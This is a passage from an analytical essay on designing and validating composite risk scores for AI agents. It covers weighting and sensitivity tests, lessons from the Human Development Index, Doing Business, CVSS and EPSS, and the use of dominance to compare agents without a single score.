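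Filling in missing data with an average works if the gaps are random, but they may not be. High-income households are less likely to report their income, and firms may likewise be less willing to describe their riskiest deployments. No statistical test can detect whether gaps follow this pattern. Suppose an assessor doesn't know the grid controller's efficacy and enters 2, the average of the other three example agents. The controller's mean then falls from 2.25 to 1.5. It would be more honest to report that the mean lies between 1.0 and 2.25, depending on the missing level, and to assume the highest plausible level until the firm provides evidence.

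The fourth step is to check which measures rise and fall together, since averaging two measures of nearly the same thing counts it twice. The fifth is to normalise the measures, which puts them on a common scale. A popular method sets the lowest observed value to 0 and the highest to 1. Among the example agents, generality runs only from 1 to 3 and efficacy from 1 to 5, so this method would make a step in generality count twice as much as a step in efficacy. It would also give the grid controller a 0 for autonomy, although its level is 2. Using the ends of the defined scale, 0 and 5, avoids both problems.

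### A weight is a rate of exchange

A weighted average multiplies each dimension's level by its weight and adds the results. The ratio of two weights determines how much change in one dimension offsets a change in the other. If efficacy has 40% of the weight and autonomy and the other two dimensions have 20% each, raising efficacy by one level adds 0.4 to the score and lowering autonomy by one level subtracts 0.2, so a two-level drop in autonomy offsets a one-level rise in efficacy.

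The weights in an average set exchange rates between dimensions, whereas most people understand them as measures of importance. The OECD calls this mismatch an inconsistency in both arithmetic and geometric averages, and says that weights measure importance only under non-compensatory methods, such as the weighted votes in ELECTRE TRI. The exchange rate also depends on the units, so doubling the numbers for efficacy without changing its weight would double how much each efficacy step counts.

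Assessors should therefore answer questions about trade-offs, such as how many levels of autonomy an agent would have to lose to make up for one more level of efficacy. This is more useful than asking them to rate the importance of efficacy from 1 to 10. An assessor who replies that no reduction would be enough wants a gate, which no weight can express.

### Stated weights and actual influence

Even a carefully chosen weight may not give a dimension the influence the designer intended. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, define a variable's influence as the share of the variation in final scores that would disappear, on average, if the variable were held fixed. When the relationship between the variable and the score is linear, this share is their squared correlation.

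They illustrate the problem with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. The three measures have the same spread, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, while publications are uncorrelated with either. Publications then have an influence of 0.23, and teaching and administration have 0.66 each, so a professor could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as research. Unequal spread has a similar effect. If the three measures are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications have 49 times their influence.

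Paruolo and colleagues then examined six published indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the stated weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for income and for life expectancy, but all four variables had similar influence on the scores, between 0.78 and 0.84. The variables were so closely correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of measures had the same weight, but holding one constant would have removed about two-thirds of the variation in scores, and holding the other constant about a tenth.

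Changing the weights often can't correct this. The researchers tried it on five indices. For four of them, matching influence to the stated weights would have required at least one negative weight, so doing better on some measure would have lowered a country's score.

The same calculation for the example agents gives a surprising result. Their plain average gives each dimension 25% of the weight.

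| Dimension | Weight | Correlation with the average | Influence (correlation squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | 25% | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Generality | 25% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Autonomy | 25% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Efficacy | 25% | −0.18 | 0.03 |

Goal complexity and generality are correlated at 0.69, so together they largely determine the ranking. Efficacy has almost no influence, and more effective agents tend to score slightly lower. Four invented agents can't show how the dimensions are related in real agents, but a company could run this check on its own agents in minutes.

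A high correlation between two measures doesn't always justify reducing the weight of either. The OECD gives the example of the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 but may still measure different things. Similarly, goal complexity and generality might rise together because better models improve both, yet each could make harm more likely in its own way. The weights should therefore depend on how harm happens as well as on the correlation.

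Double counting is harder to justify when it comes from splitting a dimension. If an assessor replaces goal complexity with separate ratings for planning and prioritising, efficacy's share of an equal-weighted average of the five ratings falls from 25% to 20%, even though nobody has decided that efficacy matters less.

A dimension's influence depends on which agents are being scored, while exchange rates come from the formula. If all of a company's agents had an efficacy of 5, efficacy would have no influence on their ranking, but it would still raise every score and could put agents over a threshold. A team ordering a review queue should therefore check influence, and a regulator setting a threshold should look first at the exchange rates.

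### Five ways to set the weights

Most national indices use equal weights. These weights are simple, and nobody can suspect the designer of adjusting them to favour a particular country. But they still determine how much a gain in one dimension offsets a loss in another, and the OECD notes that they may hide a lack of evidence for that trade-off.

Under budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 points among the dimensions, and each dimension's weight is the average number of points it receives. The process is quick and transparent, and consulting experts can give an index more legitimacy. It works best with no more than 10 to 12 measures. However, experts may give extra points to whatever they think needs urgent attention, even if it isn't what matters most. Averaging can also hide disagreements that affect the ranking. Suppose five experts give efficacy 40, 45, 50, 60 and 70 points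 and split the rest equally among the other dimensions. The coding agent narrowly outscores the grid controller with the average of 53, but the grid controller comes first with the weights of either expert who gave efficacy 60 or more.

In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare two dimensions at a time and rate how many times more important one is, from 1 to 9. Four dimensions require six comparisons, three more than the minimum, and the extra answers reveal contradictions, such as putting autonomy above efficacy, efficacy above generality and generality above autonomy. A consistency ratio measures how serious these contradictions are. The method's weakness is that the ranking can depend on which of two similar answers experts give, even when few people could defend one over the other. If experts consider efficacy three times as important as each of the other dimensions, it gets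 50% of the weight and the coding agent ranks first, but if they consider it four times as important, it gets 57% and the grid controller ranks first.

Principal components analysis takes weights from the data instead of from opinions. It finds combinations of measures that account for as much of the variation as possible, which helps correct for overlap between measures. The OECD stresses that these weights don't measure importance, and that the method can't produce any if the measures are uncorrelated. For the example agents, the first principal component gives efficacy the opposite sign from the other three dimensions, because agents with high efficacy tend to score low on the others. Using this component as a risk score would make an agent look safer for having more control over the physical world.

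"Benefit of the doubt" weighting gives each country the weights that make it look best relative to the others. A government can't complain about its weights, because no others would give it a higher score. This is a strange principle for safety ratings. If an assessor subtracts each level from 5 so that high numbers mean safety, the grid controller's goal complexity becomes 4, the highest among the example agents. Its operator could then put all the weight there and get the top score, even though the controller's efficacy becomes 0. A regulator could instead keep the original levels and choose the weights that make each agent look most dangerous, but then all four example agents would tie as the most dangerous. The grid controller has the most efficacy, the game player the most autonomy and the coding agent the most complex goals, while the research assistant shares the highest generality.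 Limits on the weights would break some of these ties, but someone would have to choose the limits.

The choice of weighting method can change a ranking substantially. The OECD applied all five methods to the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index with eight measures, using the same data for 23 countries. Norway ranked 5th with benefit-of-the-doubt weights, 12th with equal weights and 16th with the analytic hierarchy process. South Korea ranked 5th with equal weights and 2nd with the analytic hierarchy process. That process gave two measures more than 20% of the weight each, and South Korea did well on at least one of them.

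Budget allocation is the strongest option for weighting an agency score, provided that the experts see the exchange rates their points imply and the publisher reports how much their answers vary. Statistical methods are better for finding overlap than for deciding how much safety should offset a given amount of danger.

### Testing one weight, then everything together

The simplest sensitivity test changes one weight and records where the ranking changes. Let w be efficacy's share of the weight, with the rest split equally among the other three dimensions. The grid controller is two levels above the coding agent on efficacy, and a total of seven levels below it on the others. It scores higher only if

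2w > 7 × (1 − w) ÷ 3,

which means that w must be more than 7/13, or 54%. At that point, one level of efficacy offsets three and a half levels of any other dimension. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the full set of rankings.

| Efficacy's share of the weight | Ranking, from highest score to lowest |
|---|---|
| 25% to 29% | Coding agent, research assistant, game player, grid controller |
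| 29% to 36% | Coding agent, research assistant, grid controller, game player |
| 36% to 54% | Coding agent, grid controller, research assistant, game player |
| More than 54% | Grid controller, coding agent, research assistant, game player |

If the weights start out equal, the coding agent stays first even when they change considerably, but raising efficacy's weight from 25% to 30% is enough to move the grid controller out of last place.

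Testing one choice at a time can miss combinations that matter, so the OECD recommends varying all the doubtful choices together. In its Monte Carlo test, a computer makes each choice at random, calculates the ranking and repeats this thousands of times, which produces a range of ranks for each country.

A version small enough to check by hand uses three sets of weights, two codings and two kinds of average, which give twelve rankings. The first set weights all four dimensions equally, the second gives efficacy 40% and each other dimension 20%, and the third gives autonomy and efficacy 40% each and the other two dimensions 10% each. The levels are coded either as they stand or on a doubling scale of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the averages are either arithmetic or geometric.

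| Agent | Best rank | Median rank | Worst rank | Times ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Grid controller | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Research assistant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Game player | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The grid controller can rank anywhere from first to last, depending on the weights. It ranks fourth under the plain average, and a report that gave only that rank would hide this range. The coding agent usually comes first.

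The test can also show which choice causes the instability. The grid controller's average rank is 3.75 with equal weights and 2.0 with either of the other sets. The choice of weights alone accounts for 63% of the variance in its rank, the coding and the type of average account for 16% each, and the remaining 5% comes from combinations of choices. A committee that wanted a more stable rank should therefore focus on the weights.

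That won't be true of every index. In a test on the Technology Achievement Index, the OECD varied the normalisation, the weighting method, the aggregation rule and which of 20 experts supplied the weights, and sometimes left out a measure. Countries moved by almost three places on average. The aggregation rule alone explained about 25% of the variance in these shifts and the weighting method alone only 4%, but half of the variance came from interactions between choices. When the OECD fixed the aggregation rule as a weighted arithmetic average, the ranks became much more stable, and the weighting method and the choice of expert became the main sources of uncertainty. The OECD concluded that an index is very unlikely to be robust if its builders can't agree on how to aggregate.

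The share of runs in which an agent ranks first depends on which options the tester included, so it is not the probability that the agent is the most dangerous. For example, adding another set of weights that favours efficacy would raise the grid controller's share. The test also misses any mistake that all the options share, such as a missing dimension. Showing whether the score predicts harm requires evidence from outside the index.

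The handbook's last three steps are to break the score down into its parts, compare it with other measures and present it clearly. For the grid controller, the breakdown may be the most useful output, because it shows a 5 for efficacy beside three low levels.

### The price of a year of life

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010, the programme replaced the arithmetic mean of the three with a geometric mean. Rodríguez, who was then head of research at the office that produces the index, explains why in *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa*. Under the old formula, the value placed on better health didn't depend on how healthy a country already was. A country that had just suffered an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than before, and the geometric mean allows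 for that.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated the exchange rates between income and life expectancy that the new formula implied. An extra year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised annual income by 52 cents per person but shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore increase Zimbabwe's score. The implied value of an extra year was more than 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times as high.

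The geometric mean explains much of this. In an arithmetic mean, the rate at which a gain in one dimension offsets a loss in another is the same at every score. In a geometric mean with equal weights, one small step up in dimension x offsets a loss of y ÷ x steps in dimension y, where x and y are the current scores. Zimbabwe's income score was close to zero, so a tiny rise in income was a large proportional gain that could offset a serious loss of health.

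An agency score would have the same property. A small step in efficacy is worth 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 steps in autonomy at the grid controller's levels and 5 ÷ 1 = 5 steps at the game player's. Additional efficacy would therefore count least in the agent that already controls power switches.

Rodríguez replied that the index measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead lives they value, not welfare. On this view, the exchange rates don't put a price on life. Extra income does a great deal for people who lack food and shelter and almost nothing for people who are already rich, so the gap between countries' exchange rates mostly reflects how little income adds to capabilities in rich countries. The new formula also had little practical effect. Africa's average score was 62.3% of the world average under it and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

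Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that the programme couldn't dismiss exchange rates as irrelevant when it had changed the formula because the old ones were constant. Income's declining value didn't explain everything either, since the weight on longevity itself had fallen in poor countries. Ravallion's proposed alternative, based on work by Satya Chakravarty, would also have made the exchange rates vary, but with less extreme results.

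Later work partly supports each side. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible exchange rates but the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* finds that the competing formulas rank countries in mostly the same order.

Ravallion's objection is still the more important one for a regulator. Similar rankings are reassuring if people only use an index to compare countries, but an exchange rate affects what someone can do to improve a score. The 2010 index also did well on the other main check, with the closest match between stated weights and actual influence of the six indices Paruolo and colleagues studied. It would have been balanced with an arithmetic mean too. An index can therefore pass a test of influence and still contain an exchange rate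 that almost nobody would accept. Designers of an agency score should calculate its exchange rates at several real profiles, including the most lopsided ones, and ask whether they would defend each rate in public.

### When people change the data

Doing Business was a World Bank index that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments cared about their rankings. The index ended because of data irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, which staff reported internally in June 2020. Management paused the next edition and ordered a series of reviews and audits. On September 16, 2021, it ended the index and released an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, according to World Bank IEG's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, an account by the bank's own evaluators.

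Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) reports that insiders, under pressure from national governments, pushed the researchers to change their findings, and the researchers did. Al Bawaba's *World Bank to Stop Issuing Doing Business Reports* (2021) describes allegations of pressure over China's data. The alleged interference lowered Azerbaijan's result. The investigation, as quoted in Norvan Reports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*, found that an official overruled the team and demanded that it not recognise three Azerbaijani reforms in the 2020 edition.

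The World Bank had separately commissioned an outside panel to review the index's methodology, and it published the panel's findings four days after ending the index (*Report on External Panel Review of Doing Business Methodology*, 2021). Reviewing the method is different from investigating the data. A sensitivity test on weights and formulas takes the data as given, so the ranking can appear stable even if someone has altered the inputs.

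Under the plain average, raising one of the grid controller's levels by one would tie it with the game player, and raising one of the game player's levels by one would tie it with the research assistant. Many levels depend on judgement, so an assessor under pressure could make such a change without writing anything obviously false. Adding random one-level errors to the Monte Carlo test would show which ranks are sensitive to such changes, but not who had changed a level or why.

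An organisation can fix its formula before it sees the levels, record who made each later change and why, and publish enough for outsiders to recalculate the score. The International Monetary Fund's framework for judging official statistics, as the OECD describes it, also covers the legal and institutional environment in which a statistical agency works, including its independence. Independence is also a concern for anyone who rates AI agents, especially if the firm that built the agent pays for the rating or the government that publishes it wants domestic firms to do well.

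## Testing a score against raters and real harm

An independent, honest rater can still produce a score that doesn't predict harm. Before relying on a score, an organisation should check that different assessors give the same system similar scores, and that systems with higher scores cause more harm, or worse harm, than systems with lower ones. Agreement is much easier to test, because it takes only a few assessors and some agents to rate. But it doesn't establish that a score measures danger, because assessors can also agree about features that have nothing to do with danger.

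### Measuring agreement

The share of cases on which two assessors agree can be misleading. Suppose each of them sorts 100 agents into high and low risk. Both call 85 agents low and 5 high, and they disagree about the other 10, with each assessor calling 5 of those high. They agree on 90% of the agents. But each assessor calls 90 agents low, so if they had handed out the same labels at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

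κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It is low here because the assessors agree on only 5 of the 15 agents that at least one of them calls high-risk. Fleiss' kappa applies the same correction for chance to three or more raters.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a score separates systems that cause harm from systems that don't. To measure it, evaluators commonly pair every harmful system with every harmless one and calculate the share of pairs in which the harmful system has the higher score. The result is 1 for a score that separates the two groups perfectly and averages 0.5 for scores assigned at random.

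Suppose the coding agent and the grid controller cause incidents over a year, and the research assistant and the game player don't. Pairing each harmful agent with each harmless one gives four pairs. The plain average puts the coding agent above both harmless agents but the grid controller below both, so it orders two of the four pairs correctly and gets 0.5. Efficacy alone orders all four correctly and gets 1. These agents are invented, so the result isn't evidence for either score, but a company with several hundred real agents could do the same calculation. Only the order of the scores matters, so recoding the final score doesn't change the result if the order stays the same.

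Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. Suppose a model gives 100 agents a 20% chance of an incident within a year and another 400 agents a 2% chance. If it is well calibrated, about 20 agents in the first group and 8 in the second will have incidents. If only 10 and 4 do, the model separates the groups just as well, but every probability is twice as high as it should be. This makes no difference to a team using the model to order its review queue, but an insurer basing premiums on these probabilities would charge everyone double. Nobody can check an agency score's calibration until someone has matched scores to rates of harm.

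### How consistently people score software flaws

Software security offers a useful precedent because many people score the same flaws, and security companies record which ones attackers use. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to each rate four flaws from a set of eight, using version 3.1. CVSS calculates severity from the answers to eight questions, and the researchers measured agreement on three of them.

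| Question | Flaw | Share giving the most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a user have to do something? | Malicious link | 76% | 0.25 |
| Does a user have to do something? | Malicious code stored in a web page | 58% | 0.02 |
| Where can the attack come from? | Google Chrome | About 70% | 0.33 |
| Where can the attack come from? | Adobe Acrobat | About 60% | 0.21 |
| Where can the attack come from? | Intercepted connection | About 60% | 0.75 |
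| Does the damage spread to other components? | Five different flaws | About 60% each | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Finn's coefficient compares the variance of the ratings with the variance that random answers would have. The last question has two possible answers, and one participant compared asking ten people this question to tossing ten coins. If 60% of people choose one answer and 40% the other, the variance is 0.24, compared with 0.25 for random answers, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.24 ÷ 0.25 = 0.04.

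The Finn coefficient of 0.75 for the intercepted connection is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Participants split about as evenly on it as they did on Adobe Acrobat, but they mostly chose between "network" and "adjacent network", which are next to each other on the four-point scale. For Acrobat they chose between "network" and "local", which are two steps apart. With the options numbered 1 to 4, a 60–40 split gives a coefficient of 0.81 between neighbouring options and 0.23 between options two steps apart. Like an average of ordinal levels, Finn's coefficient has the weakness of assuming that the steps are equal. Studies of agreement on agency levels should publish the raw ratings too.

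Individual raters were also inconsistent over time. When 59 participants rated two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band, such as high instead of medium. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 were in a different band.

These results probably exaggerate how much people disagree in general, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions that experts had called difficult. But a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi also found substantial disagreement, and its flaws were mostly chosen at random. According to Wunder and colleagues, 38% of the ratings in that study differed in severity from those in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

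The number of years that participants had used CVSS had no effect on how often they matched the official guidance. Those who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% had never read it. The guidance was also spread over three documents, which suggests that an agency scale should put its rules for hard cases next to the levels. One participant first decided what severity felt right, then chose the answer about the attack's origin that would produce it. An assessor of agents could easily do the same, and the ratings in the profile would then all reflect a single overall judgement.

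### Whether severity predicts attacks

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested whether attackers exploit the flaws that CVSS rates as severe. They compared 49,599 flaws in the National Vulnerability Database with 1,277 that the security company Symantec had recorded in real attacks. The exploited flaws might differ from the rest in other ways that could skew the comparison, so they drew 400 random samples of flaws that resembled the exploited ones in the kind of damage they could do. In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), they liken this method to the one that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s.

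The table gives the median result from the 2013 samples.

| CVSS rating | Exploited | Not exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high (6 or more) | 48 | 912 | 5.0% |
| Low (less than 6) | 4 | 285 | 1.4% |

The rating caught 48 of the 52 exploited flaws, a sensitivity of 92%, but correctly cleared only 285 of the 1,197 others, a specificity of 24%. This two-way split scores 0.58 on the pair measure, with ties counted as half.

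Allodi and Massacci conclude that fixing flaws because they have a high score barely reduces risk, since the share of flaws that were exploited was less than four percentage points higher among those rated medium or high than among those rated low. This is a little harsh, because exploitation was so rare in the sample that the difference could never have been very large. Flaws rated medium or high were still 3.6 times as likely to be exploited as those rated low. The stronger criticism is that 95% of the flaws rated medium or high were not exploited.

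Information from outside the score was much more useful. Criminals sell "exploit kits", ready-made tools for attacking many flaws. About 76% of the flaws in these kits appeared in Symantec's records of attacks, compared with 2% of flaws that were in neither the kits nor a public collection of demonstration exploits. Symantec's records omit most attacks aimed at a single organisation, so these figures describe mass attacks only.

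FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, describes it as a measure of severity, not risk, and it was never meant to predict attacks. Even so, 59% of participants in a study by Wunder and colleagues used it to decide which flaws to fix first. People could easily misuse an agency profile in the same way. A profile might accurately describe what an agent can do but poorly predict which agents will cause harm.

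### A score fitted to attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A machine-learning program finds the combinations of features that best predicted past attacks, so nobody chooses the weights.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version. The researchers collected 6.4 million observations of attempted exploitation between July 2016 and December 2022, each recording that attackers had targeted a given flaw on a given day. These covered 12,243 of the 192,035 published flaws. The model uses 1,477 features, including the flaw's age, its CVSS answers, its vendor and whether anyone has published code for exploiting it. The researchers trained the final model on data up to October 31, 2022, made predictions on December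 1, and compared them with the attacks of the following 30 days. Testing on later data matters because a model with so many features could fit its training data closely and still predict new attacks poorly.

| Strategy | CVSS | EPSS version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix about 15% of all flaws: share of exploited flaws fixed | 33.5% | 90.4% |
| Fix about 15% of all flaws: share of fixed flaws that were exploited | 6.1% | 24.1% |
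| Fix 82% of exploited flaws: share of all flaws that need fixing | 58.1% | 7.3% |

EPSS was also well calibrated. The researchers measured this partly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for an attack and 0 for none. EPSS scored 0.0162, which they call very low, but low scores are easy to get when events are rare. Attackers targeted almost 8,000 flaws that month, or about 4%, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS's score was roughly 60% lower than that, which is still a good result.

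Attacks keep providing new data, and Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws every month. Empirical Security, a company whose staff helped create EPSS, announced a fifth version for June 15, 2026 in *EPSS V5 Is Here*, and said it was a 23% improvement over the fourth.

EPSS, a fitted score, relies on sensors that detect only attacks they have been programmed to recognise and are poorly suited to detecting attacks on medical devices and industrial equipment. The sensors also count every attempt, including failed ones and those aimed at computers that don't have the flaw. EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do, so a flaw likely to be exploited for minor harm can rank above one that is less likely to be exploited but would cause a disaster. Outsiders can't fully check the model. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*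 (2025) notes that FIRST publishes the scores and the general method but not the underlying data or code.

### What has been measured for AI agents

Agent scores have much less evidence behind them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement between raters using a method that doesn't require running the agent. Raters inspect the code that connects a language model to its tools and user, and rate five attributes on a three-level scale: what actions the agent can take, how isolated its environment is, whether its steps are fixed in advance, when it consults a person, and how easily people can see what it is doing. Much of this depends on specific settings, such as the one in AutoGen, a popular framework for building agents, that determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only before stopping, or never.

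Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, with an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, which the paper calls substantial agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for whether steps are fixed in advance, 0.65 for human input, 0.60 for the environment, 0.47 for visibility and only 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen, so an agent's possible actions are hard to find in the code.

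The low figure for actions is worrying because actions are a large part of efficacy, but it may be due more to the sample than to the raters. Eight of the ten applications got the highest level for actions, so chance agreement was high. If the individual ratings were spread like the final ones, the raters agreed about 78% of the time on actions and 80% on fixed steps. A more varied sample would show whether they can tell the levels apart.

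Code inspection also misses what happens after release. A user may approve every request without reading it, or turn on a permission that the developer left off. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click, a question that can't be answered from the code alone. They suggest comparing their ratings with tests of running agents, but they did not compare the ratings with harm.

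*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, and a second person reviewed every entry. The reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 entries, or under 3%. The low rate is encouraging, but many entries are plain facts such as a price or a release date, and a reviewer who sees an existing answer is more likely to accept it than to arrive at it alone.

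Anthropic's ratings of nearly a million tool calls come from agents in real use, which is their main advantage over code inspection. But the risk ratings are Claude's judgement of what might go wrong, and they don't record whether any harm occurred. Repeating the ratings would show whether Claude is consistent, but Claude could make the same mistake each time. Anthropic's other measures, such as how often users interrupt an agent, are counts from logs, so they avoid disagreement between raters, but someone still has to establish whether they predict harm.

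The evidence developers give for the agent scores described earlier comes mostly from invented, simulated or expert-rated cases. None of it compares scores with harm from agents in use, so it doesn't show whether a higher score means a more dangerous agent. Rater agreement is also uncertain, since OWASP's experts gave the water-treatment agent a much higher feature total the second time they rated it.

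### Why harm is hard to count

Severe harms are rare, so testing whether a score predicts them requires a very large number of agents. Suppose 2 in 1,000 high-tier agents cause a serious incident each year, compared with 1 in 1,000 low-tier agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 23,500 agents in each tier for a year. If the rates were 20% and 10%, about 200 in each tier would be enough. Minor incidents are more common and therefore much easier to study, but the agents that cause many small losses may not be the ones that could cause a disaster.

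Incident reports also lack a count of the systems in use, so they can't show how often each kind of system causes incidents. Suppose companies run 100,000 coding agents and 100 grid controllers, and a database contains 30 incidents with the coding agents and 3 with the grid controllers. The coding agents have ten times as many incidents, but the grid controllers' incident rate is a hundred times as high (3% versus 0.03%). Researchers can't easily fill this gap from public sources. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and they found published, agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents.

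Safeguards can make a good score look useless. Suppose high-tier agents would cause incidents at a rate of 8% without extra controls, and the controls prevent three-quarters of them. The observed rate falls to 2%. If low-tier agents also have a rate of 2%, the score appears not to predict risk, even though the controls went to the right agents. Monitoring high-tier agents more closely can have the opposite effect and make a score look better than it is, because it reveals incidents that would go unnoticed among other agents.

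Evaluators can separate the risk a score is meant to measure from the effect of safeguards by counting harmful actions that a safeguard blocked as well as those that succeeded. They can also compare agents just above a tier boundary with agents just below it. The two groups should have similar underlying risks, so a difference in harm mostly reflects the safeguards, provided that nobody adjusted the scores to avoid those safeguards.

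By the time researchers have a year of data, the model inside an agent may have been replaced. EPSS keeps up with change by updating its scores every day, but it can do this only because new attacks arrive constantly. Agent researchers could instead look for features that outlast a model, such as permission to make payments without approval. They would have to check that such a feature still predicts harm after the model changes.

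Laboratory tests avoid most of these problems because researchers can run as many trials as they like and count every failure. But Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all their criteria for public-sector use, which include realistic tasks. They say the size of the gap between benchmark results and real deployment is unknown.

### Data that would settle the question

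A convincing study would start with a register of deployments from many companies. At least two assessors would independently score each deployment before anyone knew whether it would cause harm, and again whenever its model, tools or permissions changed. The companies would record how many actions each agent took, which safeguards it had, and every harmful action, blocked or completed, along with the resulting loss in money or another real unit. EPSS is a precedent for this data sharing, because security companies gave its developers proprietary records on the understanding that the resulting scores would be public.

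Researchers would then freeze the formula and test it on incidents from a later period. The composite of four dimensions should also predict harm better than simpler measures, such as efficacy alone or a count of the actions an agent can take without approval. Otherwise, it adds nothing to the prediction. For a legal threshold, researchers should report how many harmful systems fell below it and how many harmless ones fell above it, because a score can rank systems well overall and still make many mistakes at the point where a duty begins.

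Agents that take millions of small actions could provide enough data within months to test a score against real harm. Assessors can't test a score for power grid controllers this way, because nobody would accept enough blackouts. For harms that severe, they will have to rely on near misses, simulations and models of how an accident could happen.

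## Reporting the full profile instead of a score

Nobody has shown that a composite agency score predicts harm, so an organisation may prefer to publish agents' levels on each dimension and rank one agent above another only when the first dominates the second. One agent dominates another if its level is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Dominance needs no weights, and it doesn't depend on which numbers an assessor assigns to the levels of each dimension, as long as higher levels get higher numbers.

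### Comparing agents without a formula

Dominance puts only one pair of the example agents in order.

| Pair | First agent is higher on | Second agent is higher on |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, research assistant | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity | Nothing |
| Coding agent, grid controller | Autonomy, goal complexity, generality | Efficacy |
| Coding agent, game player | Efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Autonomy |
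| Research assistant, grid controller | Autonomy, goal complexity, generality | Efficacy |
| Research assistant, game player | Efficacy, generality | Autonomy |
| Grid controller, game player | Efficacy | Autonomy, goal complexity |

A composite score would rank the other five pairs anyway, using whatever trade-offs between dimensions its formula implies. If the publisher leaves them unranked, readers can see which dimensions conflict.

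A ranking that leaves some pairs unordered is called a partial order. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mesinga Mwafise, 2024) explains that people usually draw a partial order as a Hasse diagram, which places each item above the items it dominates and joins them with lines. If A is above B and B is above C, the diagram omits the line from A to C because it follows from the other two. The diagram for the example agents has one line, from the coding agent down to the research assistant, and leaves the grid controller and the game player unconnected.

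That one line still rules out 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the four agents, the ones that put the research assistant above the coding agent. In the remaining 12, the coding agent is never last and the research assistant is never first, but the other two can come anywhere. The game player never ranked above second in the earlier test of weights and codings, but only because none of the options tested gave autonomy most of the weight.

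Some analysts produce a full ranking by averaging each item's position across all the compatible rankings. The average position is 1.67 for the coding agent, 2.5 for both the grid controller and the game player, and 3.33 for the research assistant. This method treats the 12 rankings as equally plausible, which is no easier to defend than using equal weights.

A composite score can hide a conflict between indicators even when its ranking is stable. *Partial Order as Decision Support between Statistics and Multicriteria Decision Analyses* gives an example with three indicators of child well-being. Ireland came first under all three sets of weights because its good results on two indicators made up for a strikingly bad result on the third. A sensitivity test on the weights would not have revealed the problem, and a government that looked only at the ranking would have seen no reason to act.

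Dominance is sensitive to errors in the ratings, however. If an assessor raised the research assistant's generality from 3 to 4, the coding agent would no longer dominate it. The same paper notes that there is still no established way to calculate how likely a result is to hold up when the data are noisy.

### Longer profiles leave fewer pairs in order

Adding dimensions makes a profile more informative but makes dominance rarer. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, give the probability that one of two random profiles dominates the other when the dimensions are independent and there are no ties:

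P(one dominates) = 1 ÷ 2^(m − 1)

Here m is the number of dimensions. Whichever agent scores higher on the first dimension has a one-in-two chance of scoring higher on each of the others. Agency scales have only a few levels, so ties are common, and a tie on one dimension doesn't prevent dominance. The table also gives the probabilities for scales with six and three equally likely levels.

| Dimensions | No ties | Six levels | Three levels |
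|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 67% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 23% | 37% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 12% |
| 12 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

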